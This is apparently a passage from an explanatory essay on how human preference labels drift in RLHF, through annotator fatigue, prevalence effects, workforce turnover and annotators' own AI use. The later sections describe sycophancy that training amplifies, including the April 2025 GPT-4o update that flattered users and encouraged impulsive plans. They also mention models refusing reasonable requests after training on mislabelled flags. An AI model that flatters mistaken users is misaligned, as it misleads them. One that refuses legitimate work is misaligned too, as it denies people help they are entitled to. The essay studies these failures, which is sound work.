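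Mou and colleagues also cite evidence from longer periods of work. In one study, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Another study compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the versions that senior staff approved. The drafts became less similar to the final versions over the day. Similarity partly recovered around lunchtime, but the recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. Similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy, since senior staff may change the wording of a correct report.

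Standards can also jump between sessions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines antithesis, setting one idea against another, in research papers. Two annotators marked which uses annoyed them. One found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch and the examples came in random order, so gradual fatigue is an unlikely cause. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the annotator labelled the second, which might have changed what the annotator noticed.

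Both annotators also saw 80 hidden repeats. The one whose rate had jumped gave the same label to 67 of them. This annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which is consistent with the jump, but two changes are far too few to confirm it. The other annotator gave the same label to 61 and changed labels in both directions about equally often, as expected from random error. Detecting drift therefore takes many repeats, especially of borderline items.

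### What happens when something becomes rare?

People's standards can also depend on what else they have been looking at. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue. For some of them, blue dots became rarer after the first 200 trials. By the end, those students were more likely to call an ambiguous dot blue than at the start. The judgments of students who saw a steady mix of colours did not change.

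The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they offered money for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening. In their last experiment, people read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

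One explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among those they have seen recently. A dot on the boundary is bluer than about half of the others when half the dots are blue, but bluer than 94% of them when only 6% are blue. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite a later experiment that supports this account. The effect shrank or disappeared when researchers also widened the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. But rank can't explain everything, because other studies found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

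The effect also occurs with written statements, which are closer to what AI annotators read. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students whether each of 240 descriptions of a person was a sign of mental illness. For half the students, the share of clear cases fell from 33% to 4%, and these students became more willing to call a description a sign of illness. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.02), so it needs replication.

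People who search for rare things often make the opposite mistake and overlook them. This is the low-prevalence effect, familiar from airport security and cancer screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably change. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%.

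The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Feedback summaries at the end of a block had no detectable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

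### Why feedback matters

Feedback can determine which of the two effects occurs. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari et al., 2021) reports both effects in the same people, using the same kind of dots. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they were told after each answer whether it was correct, and more of them blue when they were not.

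Lyu and colleagues suggest that people respond to different information with and without feedback. Without feedback, people know only their own answers, so someone who keeps saying "not blue" may suspect that they are being too strict and start saying "blue" more often. With feedback, people learn that many of their mistakes are false alarms, and they become more cautious.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. When abnormal cells were rare and participants received feedback, both groups became more cautious about calling a cell abnormal, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. A concept seems to broaden most reliably when its boundary is vague, as it is for "blue" or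 "unethical". People who already know that something is rare may become cautious even without feedback.

These habits can also outlast the conditions that caused them. Novices who had just completed the feedback trials stayed cautious for the next 120 images, although half of those showed abnormal cells and they no longer received feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports lasting effects of both prevalence and feedback among 803 people who made over 300,000 judgements of skin lesions. They took part through a commercial labelling app that offered cash prizes, which is much closer to paid annotation than a laboratory is.

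Expertise may also affect how an annotator's standards change. In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) gave doctors and medical students sets of X-rays in which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture. When fractures were rare, specialists were more reluctant to report one, while non-specialists were more willing. The evidence for this difference between the groups was weak (p = 0.04), and neither group's own change was statistically significant.

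### What this predicts for harmful answers

Preference training is supposed to make harmful answers rare, so an annotator who flags them may face the same situation as the people in these experiments. Suppose the annotator forms an impression of how harmful each answer is and flags it if the impression exceeds a threshold c. For harmless answers, the impressions follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and for harmful answers one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

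share of harmful answers missed = Φ(c − 3)

share of harmless answers flagged = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ again gives a probability from the normal distribution. With c at 1.5, both shares are 6.7%. Now suppose retraining reduces the number of harmful answers from 200 in every 1,000 to 20. The results depend on whether the annotator's threshold stays the same, falls to 1 or rises to 2:

| Situation | Harmful answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Total flags |
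|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 187 | 13 | 53 | 240 |
| After, same threshold | 19 | 1 | 65 | 84 |
| After, lower threshold | 20 | 0 | 155 | 175 |
| After, higher threshold | 17 | 3 | 22 | 39 |

Harmful answers have fallen by 90%, but with the lower threshold, the number of flags falls by only 27%. Most of the flags are now on harmless answers, and training on them could make the next policy refuse reasonable requests. With the higher threshold, flags fall by 84%, which looks like excellent progress, but the annotator now misses 16% of the harmful answers.

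Annotators often don't learn whether each label was right, and "harmful" has a vague boundary. The experiments with dots and research proposals suggest that these annotators will flag more borderline answers as clear cases become rare. Annotators whose flags are checked immediately, or who have heard that the new model is very safe, may instead miss more harmful answers. Both predictions are inferences from other tasks.

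A changed threshold should matter less when annotators compare two answers, but it can still reverse a label if the guidelines tell them never to prefer a harmful answer. An annotator might at first prefer a frank reply about drug doses to a refusal, then choose the refusal after starting to count that much frankness as harmful.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the nearest direct test, a field experiment in which people labelled data for systems that detect rare events. When 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. As targets became more common, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

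Asking more people did not solve the problem. If each of 25 annotators independently had a 51.1% chance of missing a target, a majority would miss it about 54% of the time. Extra votes help only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. But labelling rare events differs from judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so annotators in a preference-learning loop could still drift the other way.

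### Working out the criteria along the way

Annotators may also change their standards because they discover what matters only by reading answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. People who graded a language model's outputs revised their criteria as they went, much as teachers add a common mistake to the marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays and then have to re-mark the earlier ones.

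Suppose an annotator compares summaries of medicine leaflets and chooses the clearer one in each of the first 50 pairs. The next pair includes a very clear summary that gives the wrong dose, and from then on the annotator checks doses first. The labels now reflect two standards, clarity at first and safety later, but a reward model trained on all of them will treat them as if they reflected one. The annotator could fix this by reviewing the earlier pairs in which a dose was wrong.

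Criteria drift can restart whenever the model changes, because annotators may notice new faults and strengths in its outputs. If the model is retrained weekly, an annotator may therefore never settle on fixed criteria. Better answers may also raise the annotator's expectations, which is a separate cause of drift.

An annotator's new criteria aren't always better than the old ones. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examines how much people are refining their standards and how much they are reacting to the outputs in front of them. When experts and ordinary users wrote new criteria while reading outputs, some of their earlier themes became less common. The examples may have narrowed their attention. For instance, someone who reads 20 answers without a safety problem may stop listing safety as a criterion, even if the 21st answer has one.

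### Could distress affect many annotators at once?

Many annotators' standards may also change together if they share difficult working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distressing material changes what annotators prefer, which they call rater state shift. They suggest that people under strain may favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over replies that move on to advice. This is a hypothesis, and they have no direct evidence that it has happened in preference labelling.

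The argument about its consequences is simple. Let p_0 be the usual probability that annotators prefer a comforting reply, f the share of labels they give while in the altered state, and δ the change in probability that this state causes. The overall probability is then

p_0 + f · δ

If p_0 is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, annotators prefer the comforting reply 53% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't move it back to 50%. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the comforting reply 0.12 points higher. Policy training can magnify this lead because it multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/β). If the penalty β is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

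Checking whether annotators agree may not reveal drift, since people whose standards shift together can agree as often as before. Shared conditions also reduce how much independent information the labels contain. In an example from the paper, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. Their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average less certain, but it doesn't cause the bias, which would remain even if everyone worked separately.

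The argument is weakest on the direction of δ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely mainly on evidence that content moderators, who review violent or abusive material, work under sustained strain. This doesn't show that strain makes people prefer comforting replies. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of hate speech labelers, one worker described having to leave the computer every 30 minutes or so. Another said that on some days they might think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and label a tweet as acceptable. Bad moods may therefore make some people less sympathetic, which would partly cancel out any opposite reaction in others.

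Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, most of which concern how the finished models behave. One is that models affected by the shift should be especially comforting when users mention trauma or loneliness, but no warmer than usual on neutral questions. A company may also design its model to behave that way, however. The most direct prediction is that an annotator's preference for validating replies will grow as they read more distressing material. Testing it requires records of what each annotator has read, which companies rarely publish. A company could test it by giving annotators different amounts of distressing work and then asking them all to compare the same ordinary replies.

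### When is a change an improvement?

Annotators' standards can also drift because they get better at their work. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. If one of them had started checking the links, their labels would have become more useful, and a developer who adjusted those labels to fit the worker's original standard would have restored the mistake.

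It is easy to tell learning from error when a question has a right answer. Annotator 1004's run of wrong answers about cats, for example, was error. Most preference labels can't be checked this way, so a developer has to look at what caused the change. There is good reason to treat a change as error if the annotator's choice depends on the time of day, their mood or an unrelated item they have just seen. The change is more likely to be learning if they noticed a false claim or understood the guidelines better.

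The effect of rarity is harder to classify because some standards are supposed to be relative. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but that a radiologist shouldn't label more things as tumours because tumours have become rare. An annotator who picks the better of two answers is making a relative judgement, but a judgement about whether an answer helps someone make a weapon shouldn't depend on what the previous hundred replies contained.

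An annotator who flags more borderline answers after the worst ones disappear may still have learned to notice subtler dangers, now that there are fewer obvious ones. A developer could test this by mixing some clearly harmful answers back in. If the annotator goes back to accepting the borderline answers, the change probably came from the mix, as it did with the dots. If they keep flagging them and can explain the danger, learning is more plausible. The test isn't decisive, because habits formed under one mix can persist under another.

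It also helps to show annotators their old and new labels together, without saying which is which, and ask them to choose one and explain why. An annotator who has learned to check doses should be able to point to the wrong dose, while one who was merely tired may be unable to justify the label they gave then. People can invent explanations, so a reason that anyone can check, such as a false statement in the reply, is stronger evidence than a general feeling that one reply is better.

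Sometimes an annotator's earlier and later labels for the same item are both right for their time. In the hate-speech study, workers said they had to keep up with changing ideas of what counts as hateful, and one remarked that a tweet might not have qualified ten years earlier. An annotator who now labels it differently may be following the instructions as faithfully as before.

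## What happens when the people doing the labelling change?

The labels a developer collects can change even if every annotator keeps exactly the same standards. Suppose annotators fall into two groups. Group X prefers the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and group Y prefers it 30% of the time. If X supplies 70% of the labels and Y supplies the rest, the shorter answer wins

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

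of the comparisons. If the proportions are reversed, it wins only 45%. A reward model fitted to the first pool's labels scores the shorter answer higher, and one fitted to the second pool's labels scores the longer answer higher, though nobody has changed their mind.

| Share of labels from X | Shorter answer wins | Score gap in favour of the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.62 |
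| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

Policy training can magnify the difference between the two pools. With the penalty β set to 0.1, the best policy for the first pool multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by almost 490, while the best policy for the second divides them by about seven.

The shorter answer's win rate depends on each group's share of the labels, which can differ a lot from its share of the people. In a pool like Anthropic's early one, where the busiest crowdworkers each supplied about 4% of the labels, replacing one of them from group X with someone equally busy from group Y would lower the win rate by two percentage points. Eight such replacements would lower it from 65% to 49%, regardless of how many occasional workers stayed. The win rate can also change when nobody leaves. If the two groups are equally large and equally fast, the shorter answer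 wins 55% of the time. If members of Y learn to work three times as fast as members of X, that falls to 42.5%.

Keeping old labels delays the reversal. Suppose a developer collects the same number of labels in every round, keeps them all, and switches from the first pool to the second after round five. The combined data would keep favouring the shorter answer until the second pool had supplied more than 15 rounds of labels. If the developer trained only on the newest labels, the preference would reverse at once.

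### How often does the workforce change?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that Anthropic did not hold its mix of crowdworkers fixed during the project, and that their quality probably improved over time. The paper notes that this makes the weekly loop harder to judge. Later labels may have been more useful partly because better annotators supplied them. The crowdworkers who compared the finished models may also have had more in common with the later annotators than the earlier ones, which would have favoured the model trained on later labels. The test with equal amounts of data didn't control for who gave the labels. A change in the workforce could also have hurt the later data. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, so experienced workers may have moved on to more esoteric conversations.

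A pool of annotators also changes as it grows. Llama 2's fourteenth weekly batch was 45 times the size of its first. If the original annotators had all stayed and worked at their original pace, they would have supplied about 2% of it. They did get faster, so their real share could have been higher, but newcomers must have had a large influence. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also reports that different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. That observation came from example answers that annotators wrote for the model to imitate, so it may not apply equally to comparisons.

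Since then, developers have replaced whole suppliers for reasons unrelated to the labels. In June 2025 Meta agreed to take a 49% stake in Scale AI, a labelling company that also worked for Meta's competitors. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported that Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year but now intended to leave. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) describes concern that Meta might learn about its rivals' AI development. In April 2026 Meta paused work with Mercor, another supplier, after a security breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated the same breach but kept its Mercor projects running, according to The Next Web (2026).

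Other companies have changed the kind of person they hire. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 of the annotators who trained its chatbot, Grok. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* describes screenshots showing that their Slack channel shrank from 1,500 members to just over 1,000. The company told staff that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, and said publicly that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

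Mechanical Turk, which supplied about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data, closed on 30 September 2026, so anyone who wanted to repeat that project could no longer hire the same workforce there. More than 500,000 people had once signed up, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Kauffman, who worked there full-time, recalls that the work was aimed at single parents, caregivers, people with disabilities and others who faced barriers to ordinary jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a different group in the newer, better-paid workforce: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

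These newer jobs can be very short. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya, who joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing model answers and marking criteria. The project stopped two days after she started and was later cancelled. Within days Mercor offered her a different one. The article also reports Mercor's figure of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. With turnover like this, the annotators in one round could be largely different from those in the next.

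A new supplier doesn't always mean new people, though. In an article about the end of Mechanical Turk in the magazine In These Times, Krista Pawloski, who began working there in 2008, describes workers moving to competing platforms such as Outlier, Appen and Prolific well before the closure. A developer that switched to one of these platforms might get some of its old annotators back, working under different rules and pay. The news reports document turnover but don't compare how the old and new annotators would label the same answers, so the effect on any particular model is unknown.

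### Do one group's labels predict another's?

Turnover would hardly matter if different pools of annotators nearly always made the same choices. To test this for InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI split its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the excluded group 69.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired separate annotators who supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to its predecessor's about as often as the original annotators did.

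The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned more than a few individuals' habits. But it is weak evidence of how they would perform with a different kind of workforce. If 70% of a pool belongs to group X, a random fifth of that pool will also be about 70% X, so the mix in the test is nearly the same as in training. OpenAI found its separate annotators through the same vendors, so testing on them is only slightly more demanding.

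Reward models trained on other preference data predicted the choices of Meta's annotators much less well than Meta's own model did. Touvron and colleagues tested two public reward models on the helpfulness comparisons for Llama 2. These models picked the answer that Meta's annotators had chosen 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, barely above chance, while Meta's helpfulness model did so 63.2% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the team asked to choose the better answer, also did better than both public models, at 58.6%.

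Much of that gap may come from differences in the models and their training data rather than in the annotators. The public models differed from Meta's in size and design, and they were trained on other prompts and other models' answers. Meta then added public preference data to its own training set and saw no harm. That would be surprising if the annotators of the public data had preferred the opposite of what Meta's did, but a large reward model may be able to learn one standard for forum posts and another for chatbot conversations.

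Two pools of annotators are easier to compare when both judge the same material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowdworkers classified texts that the project's other human annotators had also labelled. The crowdworkers agreed with those annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another, on both more and less reliable tasks. Language models matched the annotators more closely than the crowdworkers did. These tasks had defined categories, so carelessness or unfamiliarity with the rules could explain the crowdworkers' results. Preferences leave more room for differences in taste, which more careful work wouldn't remove.

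Researchers can separate the effects of annotators' backgrounds from those of prompts and models only if they know who gave each label. The PRISM dataset, released in 2024, contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with their backgrounds and stated preferences. In PRISM, the ranking of chatbots depended on whose ratings were used. If a developer uses different annotators to rate two versions of a model, one version may score higher only because its annotators were more inclined to favour it.

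Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, has almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Before collecting it, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models did. People with different values have little to disagree about when both answers in a pair reflect similar outlooks, so the researchers prompted models to write deliberately different answers. Tests on ordinary pairs, including OpenAI's, are therefore less reassuring, because a reward model may appear to suit two groups equally well only because neither has seen the kind of answer that would divide them.

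### Which users give ratings?

When a developer collects ratings from the public, users decide whether to take part, which affects who supplies the labels. Suppose an app shows people two answers and invites them to pick one. Group X makes up 70% of its users and group Y 30%, and X favours shorter answers more often than Y does. If everyone responded, 65% of all choices would favour the shorter answer. But members of X respond to 1% of invitations and members of Y to 4%, so Y supplies 63% of the labels, and only 48% of all labels favour the shorter answer.

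The developer can correct for differences in response rates by giving more weight to labels from groups that respond less often. To do this, it needs to know which group each user belongs to and what share of all users each group makes up. The correction works as long as the users in each group who respond have the same preferences as those who don't.

That assumption fails when people's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an answer and 20% are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click a button, only 44% of the ratings are positive. If the company then moves the button where satisfied users notice it more, and 3% of them click it, 71% of the ratings are positive, even though neither the answers nor anyone's opinion has changed. Weighting by age, country or language wouldn't help, because the satisfied and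 dissatisfied users may be alike in those respects. It would be better to ask a random sample of users directly and follow up with those who don't reply.

Rewards based on behaviour, such as Cursor's, don't depend on users choosing to click a feedback button. But they have their own selection problem, because a person who makes 100 requests a day can supply 100 times as much data as someone who makes one. A developer can limit how much each person contributes, as Meta did with its most popular characters, but it still learns nothing from people who tried the product once and left.

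### When annotators use AI

Some annotators have a language model do their work, so their labels reflect the model's preferences. Most measurements of how often this happens come from writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, said they used language models for open-ended questions. It also cites a 2023 estimate of 30–40% for crowdworkers producing text. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites another 2023 finding, of up to 46% on Mechanical Turk.

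Annotators could use AI more or less often when choosing between answers than when writing them. Choosing takes less effort, so they have less reason to cheat, but it also leaves no text for a reviewer to examine. Self-reports may understate AI use, since people may not want to admit to it. Researchers have tried disabling copy and paste, showing prompts as images and giving explicit instructions, which can reduce AI use but not eliminate it.

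Some paid specialists on professional projects also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than 10,000 people. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. These accounts can't establish how common the practice is.

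One internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work rather than rely on AI detectors. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Only speed is much use for a bare preference label, which has no text to examine. Removing people on such evidence also changes the pool of annotators, and may exclude some honest ones who work quickly or write formally.

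A language model used by many annotators acts like one very busy person. If a share a of the labels comes from a model that picks the shorter answer with probability m, and people pick it with probability p, its win rate is

(1 − a) · p + a · m

If one group of annotators picks the shorter answer 65% of the time and a second group picks it 30% of the time, the shorter answer wins 53% of the labels when the second group does 34% of the labelling, and 49% when that group does 46%.

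Agreement between annotators may rise even as their labels come to contain less human judgement. Suppose two people agree 63% of the time, as in Anthropic's project, and each agrees with a language model equally often. If 34% of annotators secretly copy that model's choices, about 12% of randomly chosen pairs will consist of two copiers, who always agree. Overall agreement then rises to 67%, and a developer would be wrong to take the increase as a sign of better work.

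A model's suggestions can influence annotators' labels even when the annotators make the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested label before choosing their own. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's. Language models then scored much higher when tested against these labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The tasks were subjective, so the annotators had no answer key to check the suggestions against.

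Deliberate sabotage is a smaller problem unless it is very common. A fourth contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or purposely picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. If saboteurs supply 5% of the labels and always choose the answer they think is worse, a 65% win rate falls only to 63.5%. As long as saboteurs and honest annotators have similar tastes, sabotage can reverse the result only if saboteurs supply more than half of the labels. It could do more damage if a few people produce most of the data.

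### Whose preferences should the pool represent?

Bai and colleagues say that their reward model's scores should predict users' choices if crowdworkers represent those users well. They mainly recruited US-based workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification and vetted them by their writing. They also tried the general and international workforce and judged the quality considerably lower, though they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study. But people who write short messages or use English as a second language may want simpler answers, and this way of choosing annotators gives them little influence on the labels.

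The most obvious people to represent are the product's users. Suppose users are 70% X, but the available annotators are 30% X. The developer can multiply each X label by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each Y label by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The weighted win rate of the shorter answer then returns to 65%. Weighting reduces precision, however, and 1,000 labels weighted this way are only as informative as about 570 from a correctly balanced pool. The developer must also know who its annotators are, but Mechanical Turk was designed to keep its workers anonymous. Weighting also cannot represent a group that has no annotators.

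Representing current users also has a drawback, because they are the people the product already suits. A chatbot trained on programmers' preferences may keep getting more useful to programmers while remaining unattractive to everyone else. Users' preferences are also a poor guide when an answer affects other people. Someone who asks for help writing a threatening letter may rate the result highly, but the person who receives the letter can't rate it. For requests like these, there is a good case for asking a sample of the wider public what the model should do, even if many of them never use the model.

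Experts should have the most influence over whether an answer is correct, but a preference label doesn't separate correctness from other qualities. A physicist who compares two explanations is also choosing between a long one and a short one, or a warm tone and a dry one. A company that replaces generalists with physicists may get better judgements of the physics but also unintentionally adopt physicists' taste in prose. It could avoid this by asking the physicists only which answer is more accurate, and asking a sample of likely readers which of the accurate answers they prefer.

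On her second project, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. A fluent professional writer can check the chatbot's corrections, but the learners know better whether its tone made them want to keep practising.

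## How does the model itself change the feedback it receives?

Even if a developer kept the same annotators and their standards never changed, their labels would still change from round to round, because retraining gives them different answers to judge. Using the model may also raise people's expectations, lead them to approve of answers that don't merit it, or change what they want. A developer should respond differently to each of these effects, but they can look alike in the data.

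### Better answers are harder to tell apart

If two annotators share the same standards and each prefers the better answer with probability P, they agree with probability

P² + (1 − P)²

Early in training, the reward gap between the two answers in a typical pair might be 1.5. Some rounds later both answers are good, and the gap might be 0.3. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the first and last rows of this table:

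| Reward gap | Each annotator picks the better answer | Two annotators agree | Annotators needed for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 70% | 5 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 61% | 11 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 54% | About 30 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 51% | About 120 |

Agreement has fallen from 70% on the old pairs to 51% on the new ones, which is barely better than chance. If the annotators saw the old pairs again, they would still agree on 70% of them, so this fall isn't feedback drift.

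Closer pairs also limit a reward model's measured accuracy, because even a perfect model could predict individual labels only as often as annotators pick the better answer. The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 74%, 70% and 67% on successively better answers. If it had been perfect and all the pairs in each set equally close, those figures would imply gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71, and two annotators would have agreed on 62%, 58% and 56% of pairs. The real gaps were probably larger, because the reward model's own mistakes also lower its accuracy. More labels can reduce those mistakes, but they can't raise the limit that close pairs impose.

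Llama 2's final helpfulness reward model chose the same answer as the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had marked one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those they had marked negligibly better or unsure. Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs. Average accuracy can therefore fall because more of the pairs are close, even if the reward model hasn't changed. For example, if the shares of the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, went from 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% to 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%, this model's accuracy would fall from 68% to 63%.

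Llama 2's comparisons became harder both because the answers improved and because the examples got longer. The average example, meaning a conversation and one answer to it, grew from 547 tokens in the first weekly batch to 1,008 in the last, partly because Meta wanted longer conversations. Annotators may skim when they have nearly twice as much to read, which would help explain the growing share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings.

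### Expectations can rise

People who have used a good assistant for months may be disappointed by an answer that would once have impressed them. Similarly, students who were shown fewer blue dots began to call more of the other dots blue. This change in expectations matters most when people rate answers one at a time. Suppose a person's satisfaction equals an answer's quality minus the quality they expect, and each week their expectation moves halfway towards the quality they are getting. If an update raises quality from 5 to 7 for someone who expects 5, their satisfaction is 2 in the first week, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. A developer who looked only at the ratings might think the update had stopped working.

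Rising expectations affect comparisons less, but Bai and colleagues listed them among the possible reasons for the smaller gaps between models in their 2022 comparison. People used to good answers may see two poor ones as equally useless, which would shrink the gap between them, whereas judging both more strictly would not by itself. If the gap they perceived fell from 1 reward point to 0.6, the Elo difference would fall from 174 to 104, and the better model's win rate from 73% to 65%.

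The paper doesn't test this, and its main explanation is the change in how the models sampled text.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Annotators whose standards stay the same can still reward the wrong thing, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they preferred replies with broken web addresses. Training then makes such answers more common. The best-studied example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user even when the user is mistaken.

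Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. Divide the starting policy's replies to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Ideal training under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales, so

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M_agree / M_correct

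where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's replies of each kind. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing reply 57% of the time, which puts it 0.3 reward points ahead. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise 20-fold. A policy that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time now does so 83% of the time. A policy that agreed only once in 1,000 replies reaches just 2%, so a model that is already confident of the facts has much less to lose.

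The effect of light training depends on the average reward for each kind of reply, but heavier training gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring replies. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing replies score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time, for a lower average of 0.3. If the policy starts out agreeing 20% of the time, lighter training with β at 2 reduces this to 17%, but heavier training with β at 0.5 raises it to 58%. A developer who tested a lightly trained version could conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy, and then get much more of it from a longer run.

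In experiments with several models and datasets, some with deliberately introduced biases, the reward gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising. To use this penalty, a developer needs a way to recognise when a reply agrees with a user who is wrong, but the user's error is often what annotators failed to notice.

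### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case involved GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised people too readily and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

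OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger because it can favour agreeable replies.

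A small change in weighting can make training favor flattery even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, while a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 2 points above. The flattering reply is 0.25 points behind overall if the thumbs reward has 25% of the total weight, and 0.2 points ahead if it has 40%. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, training divides the odds of the flattering reply relative to the honest one by about 12 in the first case and multiplies them by about 7 in the second.

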